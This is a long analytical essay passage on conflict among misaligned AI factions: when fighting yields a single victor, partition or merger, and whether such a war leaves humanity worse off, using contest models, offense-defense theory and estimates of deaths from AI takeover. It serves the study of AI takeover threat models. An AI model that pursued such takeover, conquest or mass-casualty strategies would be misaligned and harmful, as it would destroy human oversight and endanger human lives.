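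A simple version with two AI factions shows why diminishing returns matter. Let *H*ₐ and *H*ᵦ be the hardware that A and B control after a round of fighting, and *F*ₐ and *F*ᵦ the hardware they put into that round. Then

*H*ₐ/*H*ᵦ = (*F*ₐ/*F*ᵦ)ᵐ.

The exponent *m* is the *decisiveness* of fighting, which is how strongly an advantage in effort is magnified into an advantage in results.

Suppose A starts with 60 per cent of the hardware and B with 40, a ratio of 1.5, and both always put the same fraction of their hardware into fighting. Each round then raises the ratio to the power *m*, so A's lead shrinks if *m* is below 1, stays the same if *m* is 1, and grows without limit if *m* is above 1. If *m* is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.22 after one round and 1.11 after two, approaching equality. If *m* is 1.5, the ratio rises to 1.84, then 2.49, then 3.93, and after six rounds A has 99 per cent of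 the hardware.

Stable rivals needn't be equal. If A always puts *g* times as large a fraction of its hardware into fighting as B does, and *m* is below 1, the ratio of A's hardware to B's settles at *g* to the power *m*/(1 − *m*). With *g* = 1.1, A ends up with 1.1 times as much hardware as B if *m* is 0.5, 2.4 times as much if *m* is 0.9, and more than 12,000 times as much if *m* is 0.99. In the last case, B would still exist, but A would in practice be a singleton.

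The income condition can fail even when decisiveness is low enough. Suppose each of two factions chooses the fighting effort that leaves it the most hardware for other work in the long run. Each will then put a fraction *m*/(2 − *m*) of its hardware into fighting. If *m* is 0.5, that fraction is a third, and each faction has a third of the world's hardware left for other work. If *m* is 0.8, the fraction is two-thirds, and each has only a sixth left. A faction that needed a fifth of the world's hardware to run its power stations and replace worn-out chips couldn't survive in the second case.

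The more factions there are, the less hardware each has left for other work. With *m* at 0.5, five factions would each have about 11 per cent of the world's hardware left, and six would each have about 9 per cent. If each needed 10 per cent to keep going, no more than five could coexist.

The argument also assumes that fighting divides the hardware between the two sides. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the same kind of formula for the chance of winning, but the winner takes everything. A faction with 60 per cent of the hardware would have a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 0.5, and a 65 per cent chance if it is 1.5. Either way, only one faction would be left after a single fight. Low decisiveness therefore preserves a rivalry only if each battle transfers just a small share of the hardware.

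*The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006) notes that rivals in Hirshleifer's model stop coexisting stably at a decisiveness of 1, but only if each side acts as a single agent. In Hausken's model, each side is a group with a collective action problem, because its members gain by leaving the fighting to one another. Such groups can remain stable rivals at a higher decisiveness, although fewer can coexist as decisiveness rises. An AI faction of loyal copies is more like a single agent, while a coalition whose members neglect shared work is more like one of Hausken's groups. Poor cooperation within factions could therefore help several of them survive.

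Anarchy can also break down without producing a ruler. Hirshleifer uses *amorphy* for a situation in which nobody holds resources and everyone consumes them on the move, like fish in the open sea. AI factions might end up like this if they could break into almost any computer but couldn't keep others out. Each would use whatever machines it could reach, and none would control enough to rule. No faction would have much reason to build a chip factory that others could take over the next day, so the supply of working machines would probably shrink.

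No one has measured how decisive a war between AI factions would be. Decisiveness would probably be high if a winner could quickly put captured machines to work, and low if defenders could prevent this.

### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that a great deal can change when both sides double their forces, whereas the ratio formula implies that nothing does. In their models of invasion and hacking, growing investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

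Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model has a front that can be attacked at several points. Suppose there are ten points, at most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each, and attackers need twice the defenders' strength to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker sends a full unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through. Their historical example is France's Maginot Line, which didn't cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost. Germany's invasion plan in the Second World War exploited the gap.

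Hacking follows a similar pattern. Suppose a faction's software has 100 flaws, attacker and defender search for them independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to know 9 that the defender has missed. This number rises to 25 if each finds 50, falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and reaches zero if each finds all 100.

Very capable AI systems might therefore become safe from one another's hacking, which would remove the quickest route to a single victor. But a low expected number of unrepaired flaws can be misleading, because an attacker may need only one. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker knows an average of 0.99 unrepaired flaws, which means it has a 99 per cent chance of knowing the one the defender missed. To be safe, a faction that ran the same program everywhere would have to find every flaw.

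Separate layers of protection would make this easier. An attacker that had to get through three independent layers, with a 10 per cent chance of knowing an unrepaired flaw in each, would have a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through all three.

The model also assumes that no new flaws appear. A faction that kept rewriting its software to stay ahead of its rivals would keep adding new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they find flaws faster than new ones arrive. But the two sides' searches may not be independent. Two AI systems with similar training could find mostly the same flaws, which would help the defender. When Garfinkel and Dafoe were writing, people could still find flaws that automated tools missed. AI's discovery of the PHP flaws in 2026 suggests the search is speeding up, but it doesn't show how close defenders are to finding every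 flaw.

Defenders may never gain the advantage against missiles, however much both sides invest. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target. On average, one missile gets through if the attacker fires 10, and 100 get through if it fires 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think this might be possible with drones, which can hover and coordinate, but they are far from certain. Two factions could therefore be able to bomb each other's factories even if neither could hack the other. Bombing would do more to ruin a rival than to strengthen the attacker, who could not use the ruined factories.

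The shift in advantage from attack to defense could itself start a war. If the stronger faction expected its rival to become unconquerable in two years, it would have a reason to start a preventive war while it could still win. The factions might therefore have to survive a very dangerous period before a lasting rivalry could form.

Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. However, easy conquest may not cause the worst wars. In the model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short, with small losses. An intermediate advantage is worst for both states because they need many weapons to deter attacks, and any wars they fight are large. A long war between AI factions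 is most likely when attackers have this intermediate advantage.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that technology often changes the balance between offense and defense, partly because deaths from conflict show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that such deaths don't measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. Few people might die even if weapons were nearly impossible to stop, as long as everyone was afraid to use them.

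### Three factions

With three factions, the weaker two can unite against the strongest. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook ask when self-interest alone can preserve every state if nobody enforces agreements. In their model, each state tries to get as much as it can of a single divisible resource, which also helps it defeat its enemies.

Suppose three AI factions, A, B and C, hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the world's hardware, and the side with more hardware always wins. A could conquer B or C if they fought separately, but together they have 60 per cent. If A attacked C, B would have good reason to defend C, because A would have 65 per cent after conquering C and could then conquer B. C has the same reason to defend B, so A can't profit from attacking either of them.

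A could instead invite C to help it conquer B. If A took 20 of B's 35 points and C took 15, A would have 60 per cent and C 40, and A could turn on C next. C should therefore refuse any deal that gives A more than half, so the best A could safely get from C is a 50-50 split. B can match this by giving A 10 points, which brings A to 50 per cent without a war. B and C would then have 25 each, just enough to hold A off together.

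The balance breaks if A's share of the hardware passes 50 per cent. If A's hardware grew by 10 per cent a year and its rivals' by 5 per cent, A would take about nine years to get there from its original 40 per cent. B and C could see this coming, which would give them a reason to attack while they were still stronger together. The balance also fails if A can destroy C before B reacts, or if B holds back and hopes that C will do most of the fighting.

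Luck also makes it less secure. Under the squared formula used earlier for battles, an alliance with 60 per cent of the hardware has only a 69 per cent chance of beating A in a single decisive battle. If A is willing to take the risk, it may attack even though the alliance is stronger.

B and C could also end the balance by merging through a values handshake. Their joint successor would have 60 per cent of the hardware and could conquer A, so A should try to prevent the merger or join it. The three-way balance lasts only while B and C cooperate closely enough to defend each other but remain separate.

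### From many factions to a few

A balance of power may be harder to keep when there are more competitors. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a society in which any number of family lines or social groups compete for resources. Each group's power decays without upkeep, and adding to it gets harder the faster the group builds. A group's chance of winning depends on the differences between the groups' power, not on the ratios.

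In this model, the value to a group of a little more power is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's chance of winning. Closely matched groups push one another to keep building, which Papazyan calls the Red Queen effect. Groups far ahead or far behind have less reason to build (the discouragement effect).

With two equal groups, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, with eight it is 0.109, and with nine it is 0.099. Suppose a group must give up 0.1 on the same scale to maintain its last unit of power. Eight equal groups would all find this worthwhile, but nine would not. If one of the nine then got slightly ahead and had a 15 per cent chance of winning, another unit would be worth about 0.13 to it, so it would keep building. The other eight would each have less than an 11 per cent chance and would let some of their power decay.

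Papazyan proves that equality becomes unstable once a society is large enough. Only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies remain stable. The result holds even if groups can bargain over a peaceful split before they fight.

This gives some reason to expect that a hundred AI factions would not stay equal for long. It gives less reason to expect a singleton, because small groups can remain equal, and an oligarchy of three independent factions isn't a singleton. Even in a dictatorship, weak groups survive and have a small chance of winning each conflict. If losing factions disappeared instead, the number of rivals might fall far enough for equality to last.

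Papazyan models inequality within human societies, and each player in the model lives for only one period. Papazyan notes that the results change if players are patient enough. AI factions with very distant goals might be that patient.

### Borders without a ruler

Bargaining can also leave several factions in place. Rutten (1997), in *Anarchy, Order, and the Law*, uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how people can keep agreements without a state. If his payoffs are applied to a border between two AI factions, each side gets 10 a year while both respect the border. If one cheats, it gets 15 that year and its victim gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 5.

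Suppose the victim responds by never respecting the border again. The cheating faction gains 5 in the first year and loses 5 in every later year. Cheating leaves it worse off as long as it values next year's gains more than half as much as this year's.

The threat disappears if the victim doesn't survive, as with the bankrupt firms in Wiseman's price wars. Suppose a surprise attack has a chance *s* of destroying the rival for good, after which the attacker gets 20 a year. If the attack fails, each side gets 5 a year from then on. A very patient faction compares 10 a year from peace with an average of 20*s* + 5(1 − *s*) from attacking, so it attacks if *s* is more than one third. A partition between patient factions therefore needs strong defenses as well as a border that both accept.

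Other factions could help enforce the border. Rutten describes merchants in medieval Europe who took their disputes to judges at trade fairs. A merchant who ignored a ruling risked losing the business of all the other merchants. In East Africa, an official called the leopard-skin chief settled disputes over cattle. He had no power to enforce his decisions, and people obeyed partly because others would punish them if they didn't. A group of AI factions could use an unarmed arbitrator in the same way. The arbitrator wouldn't be a singleton, unlike an enforcer that controlled most of the world's chips.

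Rutten warns that this kind of enforcement requires everyone to know who has cheated, and in a large group, finding out can take so many resources that it uses up the benefits of cooperation. He also points out that an agreement can be stable and still be morally bad. AI factions could keep a border for centuries by letting each do whatever it liked with the people on its own side.

### Goals that a limited share can satisfy

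Partition is easier if the factions don't want everything. If A could fully achieve its goal with 30 per cent of the world's hardware and B with 40 per cent, a border could give both all they wanted, and neither would gain more by winning a war.

Limited goals prevent war only when the factions don't have too much to fear from each other, since even a faction with a modest goal might attack to make itself safer. If faction B had a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying faction A, A would face a 63 per cent chance of destruction within a century. An immediate attack with a 5 per cent chance of failure would look much safer. If good defenses reduced the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent, the risk over the century would be only about 1 per cent, and A would do better to leave B alone.

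### Retaliation that makes victory worthless

A weaker faction can protect itself by ensuring that its conqueror would gain little. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government and a rebel group that can divide a country's resources or fight over them. If they fight, the winner gets only a fraction *α* of the resources, because war degrades the rest.

Suppose A has 60 per cent of the world's hardware and a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. War is then worth 0.9*α* to A, where *α* is the fraction of hardware that survives. If *α* is below two-thirds, this is less than the 0.6 A already has, so B can deter A if it can make the war destroy more than a third of all hardware. If the war would destroy 95 per cent, A would prefer even a 5 per cent share to fighting.

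Losing hardware on Earth would hardly matter to a faction with unlimited ambitions, so to deter such a faction, A, a rival faction, B, would have to threaten A's survival. If war gave A a 90 per cent chance of defeating B but only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the retaliation, A would have at most a 45 per cent chance of ruling the universe. If A valued half of the universe half as much as all of it, A would do better to accept an even split.

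B also has to convince A that it would carry out the threat. Once B has lost, it may gain nothing by retaliating, so it might rely on weapons that fire automatically. A false alarm could then ruin both factions. If the chance of such an accident were 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 39 per cent. Deterrence would prevent a singleton for as long as it worked, and if it failed, the damage could leave nobody able to form one.

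### Distance

An attacker loses strength on the way to a distant target. If only a tenth of its forces arrive in working order, it has to send more than ten times the defender's forces to outnumber them. A fleet sent to capture a base in another star system also has to carry enough fuel to slow down when it arrives.

Destroying a distant target is easier than conquering it, because a projectile doesn't have to stop when it arrives. At a tenth of the speed of light, one kilogram has about as much kinetic energy as a 100-kiloton nuclear explosion releases. Factions might therefore be able to destroy distant targets that they couldn't conquer.

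The defender's warning time depends on the projectile's speed. A projectile launched from Alpha Centauri at a tenth of the speed of light would give the solar system about 39 years to prepare, because the light from the launch would arrive first. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the warning would be only about six months. With 39 years' warning, a small base could change its speed by one metre per second and, ignoring gravity, shift its position by more than a million kilometres, although the projectile might also steer. A planet couldn't avoid the attack this way, so a faction that wanted to be safe from distant attack would have to spread out.

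Distances within the solar system offer much less protection, since ships can cross them in months or years. A war among AI factions would also probably begin on Earth, and the winner could try to stop others from leaving. Distance therefore prevents consolidation mainly if a rival reaches another star before the war ends.

### Conditions and likely outcomes

The table shows which outcome each condition favours. Several conditions could hold at once and favour different outcomes. "Partition" here includes any lasting division among independent factions, with or without a formal treaty.

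| Condition | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness is above 1 and a winner can use captured hardware at once | One victor |
| Decisiveness is well below 1 and every faction can afford to keep fighting | Long war, or partition if they agree on a border |
| All of a faction's machines share a flaw that only its rival has found | One victor |
| Defenders find nearly every flaw and can also stop physical attacks | Partition |
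| Attackers have a moderate advantage | Heavy arming, with a long war if deterrence fails |
| The strongest of three factions has less than half the hardware and the others help each other quickly | Partition |
| The strongest faction passes half, or the others fail to unite | One victor |
| Many factions compete and power is costly to maintain | A few strong factions, which may then fight or divide the world |
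| Factions can trust a joint successor but not a treaty | Merger |
| Factions can enforce a treaty and trade cheaply | Partition |
| Limited resources satisfy every faction and their borders are secure | Partition |
| A losing faction can destroy most of what the winner would gain | Partition while deterrence works, mutual ruin if it fails |
| Protected outsiders keep helping the weaker side | Long war or a cold peace |
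| New rivals keep appearing | Partition, with the established factions united against newcomers |
| A faction settles around another star before the war ends | Partition, or mutual ruin if both sides attack from a distance |

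## Whether war leaves humanity worse off than a peaceful merger

Whether war leaves humanity worse off than a peaceful merger depends on how many people the war would kill who would otherwise have lived, and on whether the fighting changes what kind of AI rules afterwards. The number of AI powers left after a war doesn't show whether it made people worse off, because people could live or die under one power or under several.

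### How a war would harm people

Wars usually kill more people through disease and hunger than through weapons. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* (Jawad, Hone and colleagues, 2020) studied death rates in 193 countries between 1990 and 2017, excluding battle deaths. It found that a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year was followed by about 82 extra civilian deaths per 100,000 people. It attributed 29.4 million civilian deaths to wars over the whole period, including 21 million from infections, malnutrition and complications of pregnancy and birth. The relative increase in death rates was largest among children up to age five.

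That is about a million deaths a year, which *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* compares with roughly 50,000 recorded deaths a year in conflicts involving a state. In the civil war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about 95 per cent of deaths resulted from damage to civilian infrastructure, such as farms, water supplies, hospitals and power lines.

If the whole world suffered indirect deaths at the rate Jawad and colleagues found, about 6.5 million people would die this way each year. A war between AI factions could be much worse, because the factions would attack power stations and computer networks, and there might be no peaceful countries left to send food and medicine. ALLFED is a group that studies how to feed people after disasters. Its *Catastrophic risks to food* lists a coordinated cyberattack among the events that could shut down electrical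 grids, and estimates that a total collapse of industry could cut staple food production by up to 48 per cent because farms would run out of supplies.

*Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (Jehn 2026) cites research that the world stores enough food for about nine months. If production fell by 48 per cent and people ate as much as before, these stores would cover the shortfall for about a year and a half, assuming that food could still reach those who needed it.

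Nuclear weapons could do the most damage. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool both hemispheres within weeks, with the lowest temperatures two or three years later. *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. It also cites a rival team that expects less soot and milder effects. Jehn notes that a nuclear winter could be anywhere from impossible to certain, depending on which estimate of how easily modern cities burn is used. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds that the largest uncertainties are about the fires and how people would respond.

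The number of famine deaths would depend heavily on how people respond. Jehn explains that the estimates assume a complete end to the food trade and little adaptation. Other research found that trade, food aid and rapid changes in farming could prevent many, and perhaps all, of the deaths. But people would struggle to organise these measures if warring AI factions owned the ports and ships.

The factions might avoid some of this destruction out of self-interest. A nuclear winter would reduce the output of solar panels, so a faction that relied on them would have a reason not to burn cities. It would have no such reason to avoid spreading a disease that killed people but didn't damage machines.

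The table separates the harm that war would add from harm that could also follow a merger.

| Harm | How war could cause it | Could a peaceful AI order cause it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Death from weapons | Missiles, drones or diseases kill people near a target, or people a rival depends on | Yes, if people resist or the AI wants them dead |
| Loss of power and water | Factions attack each other's grids | Yes, if the AI takes the electricity for itself |
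| Loss of food and medicine | Fighting stops ships and factories | Yes, if the AI stops running them for people |
| Loss of land and industry | Factions use farms and factories to build weapons | Yes, if it uses them for its own projects |
| Nuclear winter | Burning cities fill the upper air with smoke | Only if the AI used nuclear weapons to take power from people |

### Deaths that could follow either route

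*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took effectively all power. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that about half of all living people would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction was about 25 per cent. He described the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

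Greenblatt expects most of the deaths to come from industrial expansion. AI systems might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials, and he thinks this would kill about 30 per cent of people on average, with a 15 per cent chance of extinction. If people survive the expansion, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25 per cent of them, because mass killing could help AI systems gain or keep power. He also sees an 8 per cent chance that AI systems would kill many people because they actively wanted to. Combining these, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies, and expects about 35 per cent of people to die otherwise.

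His total is well below 100 per cent because keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks AI systems would probably have some small reason to spare people, such as caring slightly about them or expecting a reward from aliens who did. After allowing for ways this could fail, he puts the chance that such small motives would be enough at about 70 per cent.

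Others disagree, including one reader of the post who put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Another, in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, objected that a billionth of the universe's resources could still be a whole galaxy. An AI that valued people slightly might value the galaxy more, just as someone who much prefers peaches to apples may never buy an apple. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up that billionth. That definition makes his argument consistent but leaves open how likely an AI is to care that much.

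Industrial expansion or deliberate hostility could kill people after either a merger or a war, but war could make these deaths more likely because an AI with a rival loses more by sparing people. Suppose two equal factions are each doubling their hardware every year, and one delays for a month to keep people alive. It falls about 6 per cent behind. Under the squared formula used earlier for battles, its chance of winning a decisive battle drops from 50 to about 47 per cent. The faction has therefore lost about 6 per cent of its chance of having a future, whereas an unchallenged ruler would lose a billionth of its future by the same delay. Greenblatt similarly says that slight concern for people may not save them if AI systems are in an industrial race and can't coordinate.

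He also expects more deaths if there are many rogue AI systems, because one of them is then more likely to benefit from something like a pandemic. Weaker systems might also kill more people, since they would find it harder to take power safely while people were still a threat. But an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a time, and a faction at war could need such allies more than a merged system would.

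### Comparing war with a merger

The comparison needs three numbers. Let *q* be the chance that the war ends in consolidation. Let *g* be humanity's gain if several powers survive instead of one, and let *d* be the harm that the war adds. If the single order is the same whichever way it forms, war is worse than a merger when

(1 − *q*)*g* < *d*.

War leaves humanity worse off than a peaceful merger if the damage it does is greater than its expected benefit. That benefit is the chance that war leaves several powers instead of one, multiplied by how much better off people would be with several.

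Suppose that half of humanity would survive under a single AI order and 80 per cent under several powers. If outcomes are measured by the share of people who survive, *g* is 0.3. The war would kill 10 per cent of people, but half of those would have died later anyway, so *d* is about 0.05. If *q* is 0.9, the possible benefit is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is less than *d*, so war is worse. If *q* is 0.8, the benefit is 0.06, so war is better. The two routes are equal when *q* is about 0.83. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for a war between AI systems.

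A very destructive war is worse than a merger, whatever its chance of leaving several powers. The benefit is at most *g*, so if *g* is 0.3 and the war kills 40 per cent of humanity who would otherwise have lived, a merger is better at every value of *q*. By contrast, a war fought mostly through software might kill so few people that even a small chance of several powers would outweigh the damage.

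The formula also assumes that peace always ends in a merger. If peace leads to consolidation with probability *r*, the condition becomes

(*r* − *q*)*g* < *d*.

If *r* and *q* are both 0.8, the left side is zero, and war is worse if it does any harm. When *g* is positive, war can be the better route only if it is less likely than peace to leave a single ruler. A treaty that left several AI powers in place would therefore strengthen the case for peace, even though it would count against the convergence claim.

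Counting survivors leaves out how well they live and how many people are born later. If a war killed 20 per cent of people and the population then grew by 1 per cent a year, it would return to its former size in about 22 years. A permanent AI order would affect every later generation. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will give the war's destruction a lot of weight. Someone who cares as much about all future people might prefer even a terrible war to a merger, if the war gave humanity a slightly better chance of a good future.

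If every possible AI order would kill everyone, *g* and *d* are both zero, and war changes only when and how people die. War could take away people's last good years, such as the short period of wealth in *AI 2027* before Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them. But it could also delay their deaths. Suppose a merged system would kill everyone within a year, whereas two warring factions would kill 5 per cent of the survivors each year for ten years before the winner killed the rest. With war, the average person would live nearly eight more years, though perhaps in hunger and fear.

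### Whether several AI powers are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that *g* is positive, partly because some of the surviving systems may be aligned. In their thought experiment, each superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example works best when many systems survive. If each system independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, two survivors would include at least one aligned system 19 per cent of the time, and ten survivors would do so 65 per cent of the time. But systems with similar training might all have the same flaw, in which case ten could be little better than one. A single aligned system among ten might also be too weak to protect anyone, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity may need a critical mass of aligned systems.

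This reason for thinking that *g* is positive disappears if every faction is misaligned, as the war argument assumes. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think *g* is positive because people could still have influence in a coalition, as small countries do in alliances. Suppose one faction has 49 per cent of the world's hardware, another has 48, and people have 3. If the side with more hardware always wins, either faction would need people's help to be sure of victory, and people could ask for protection in return. They would have much less to bargain with if the factions had 70 and 27 per cent.

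On balance, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one ruling AI, but their preference depends on how often the superintelligences would fight. In a long and pointless war between them, humanity could become a civilian casualty. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that it might then be safer to gamble once on one ruling AI being aligned. This exception matters a great deal here because the comparison begins with a war.

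Economic theory offers a different reason to prefer several rulers, which doesn't require any of them to care about people. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that is too strong for people to punish but wants something they produce, such as zinc. It can seize everything now or take a smaller amount every year. Let *S* be what it gains by seizing everything, *T* what it gains each year by taking less, and *s* what it could get in each later year after seizing everything once. Let *δ* again be the value of next year's gains relative to this year's. It takes the smaller amount if

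*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI holds back from seizing everything as long as *δ* is at least 0.5. Seizing everything reduces its later gains because people flee to a rival AI or, if there is none, because they have less reason to produce anything. Thompson concludes that people do worse when the AI has no rivals but can still avoid catastrophe.

In the model, a patient AI leaves people with the same loss whether or not it has rivals. Rivals reduce the loss when the AI is impatient, because people can then escape to a ruler that takes less.

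War could remove this protection by making the future less certain. Suppose the AI in this example has a *δ* of 0.95 but a 50 per cent chance of still holding its territory next year. It should then value next year's zinc at 0.475 of this year's, below 0.5, so it takes everything now. People might also be unable to flee across a front line. Thompson suggests they could still make only enough for themselves, which would give a patient AI a reason to pay for more in advance.

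All of this depends on the AI needing people's work. Thompson argues that it might, because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere. But an AI with enough robots might want the mine without needing the miners. In that case, neither competition nor patience gives it a reason to leave people alone.

Competition could also make the surviving AI systems less friendly over time. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge notes that an AI that spends some of its effort on people will expand more slowly than one that doesn't. If a selfish AI doubles its hardware every year, and a friendly one grows by 95 per cent because it spends the rest on people, the friendly one will have about 60 per cent as much hardware as its rival after 20 years. Millidge also sees an advantage in having many AI systems, since people can learn from the first one's flaws and try again. But people would still need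 to be free to train new systems, which the established powers might not allow.

### Different victors

War and agreement might also put different kinds of AI in charge. A faction that protects people during a war has less to spend on fighting. Suppose two factions have equal hardware, and one uses 10 per cent of its hardware to keep hospitals and farms running. Under the squared formula, that faction has about a 45 per cent chance of winning a decisive battle. In a war of many battles, its disadvantage would grow. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a similar problem, an *alignment tax*, which is the ability a system might lose because its developers had to make it safe.

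This is a reason, though not a very strong one, to expect a more ruthless victor. People might work for the friendlier faction or sabotage its rival, and this help could be worth more than the 10 per cent. A ruthless faction might also waste resources on killing people who posed no threat.

A merger can protect people even if most of the factions don't care about them. Suppose faction A cares somewhat about people, faction B doesn't care at all, and A has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. If they fight, people have a 40 per cent chance of living under A. If they merge and A gets 40 per cent of the influence, the joint successor could keep everyone alive, because this needs only a tiny fraction of the world's resources. A guaranteed 40 per cent of the influence is therefore much better for people's survival than a 40 per cent chance of all of it.

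The difference could be larger with more factions. If each of four factions had an independent 30 per cent chance of caring enough to spare people, a victor chosen at random would spare them 30 per cent of the time, while a merger of all four would include at least one such faction 76 per cent of the time. The victor of a war could therefore kill people who had survived the fighting and whom a merged order would have spared.

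This advantage isn't guaranteed. A faction that cared only slightly about people might give up its say over them to get more of something it valued more. The successor could also hold a lottery and serve only the winning goal, which would make a merger as much of a gamble as war. Hostile goals can survive a merger too. If each of four factions had an independent 8 per cent chance of wanting to kill people, there would be a 28 per cent chance that at least one did. A compromise between that faction and the others might still leave many people dead.

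The argument for merging also changes if people value more than survival. If A would use everything it controlled for people's benefit, and twice as many resources did twice as much good, a 40 per cent chance of total victory would be worth as much as a guaranteed 40 per cent of the resources. War would then be worse than merging only because of the damage it did.

### Quick wars and long ones

The features that make a war likely to produce a single AI order can weaken the case that war leaves humanity worse off than a peaceful merger. A quick, decisive war makes a single ruler likely, but it may leave people with most of their food, electricity and medicine. A long war harms people for years, but it gives rivals more chances to reach a stalemate or find help.

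The table uses *g* = 0.3 again to compare four imaginary wars with a merger. The last column shows the change in the share of humanity that survives.

| Imaginary war | Chance of consolidation (*q*) | Harm added (*d*) | Possible benefit, (1 − *q*)*g* | Compared with a merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software attack that lasts a day | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.4 points worse |
| A limited war that often ends in stalemate | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 4 points better |
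| A war that lasts for decades | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 13 points worse |
| A short nuclear war | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 37 points worse |

The software attack best supports the claim that war leads to a single AI order, but it has little bearing on whether war leaves humanity worse off than a peaceful merger. The decades-long war does far more harm and is much less likely to leave one ruler. The nuclear war shows that a war can be short and decisive but also extremely destructive. A quick war is safer for people only if the attacker can win without destroying what they depend on.

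Human wars give some support to this pattern. The population of parts of Germany and eastern Europe may have fallen by a third or more during the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), according to *Environmental Health*. *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014) compared kinds of civil war using two datasets, one of 147 wars between 1944 and 2004 and one covering 903 years of conflict. Guerrilla wars, in which lightly armed rebels fight a stronger army, lasted longest and involved the most violence against civilians. Conventional wars, with heavy weapons and clear front lines, were shorter but killed more people on the battlefield relative to their length.

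Civilians suffer in guerrilla wars partly because guerrillas depend on them for hiding places and secrecy, so both sides use violence to control them. This may not apply to AI. A beaten AI faction might hide in computers instead, which would give its enemy less reason to terrorise people. The enemy could still shut down whole networks to find the last copies, and people who relied on those networks would suffer until the search ended.

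Balcells and Kalyvas also found that indecisive wars don't always do the most harm. Civil wars in which both the government and the rebels were poorly armed tended to be short, killed the fewest people and were the most likely to end in a compromise. Two weak AI factions might similarly fight briefly, find that neither could win and agree to divide the world. People would then suffer relatively little and might gain from having more than one ruler.

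The gain depends on the peace lasting. Suppose humanity gains 0.3 if several powers stop fighting and loses 0.3 if they don't. If they stop three-quarters of the time, the average gain is only 0.15. In the earlier example with *q* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.05, the possible benefit of war then falls from 0.06 to 0.03, and war is again worse than a merger. If the powers were as likely to keep fighting as to stop, the average gain would be zero, and any damage from the first war would make the merger better.
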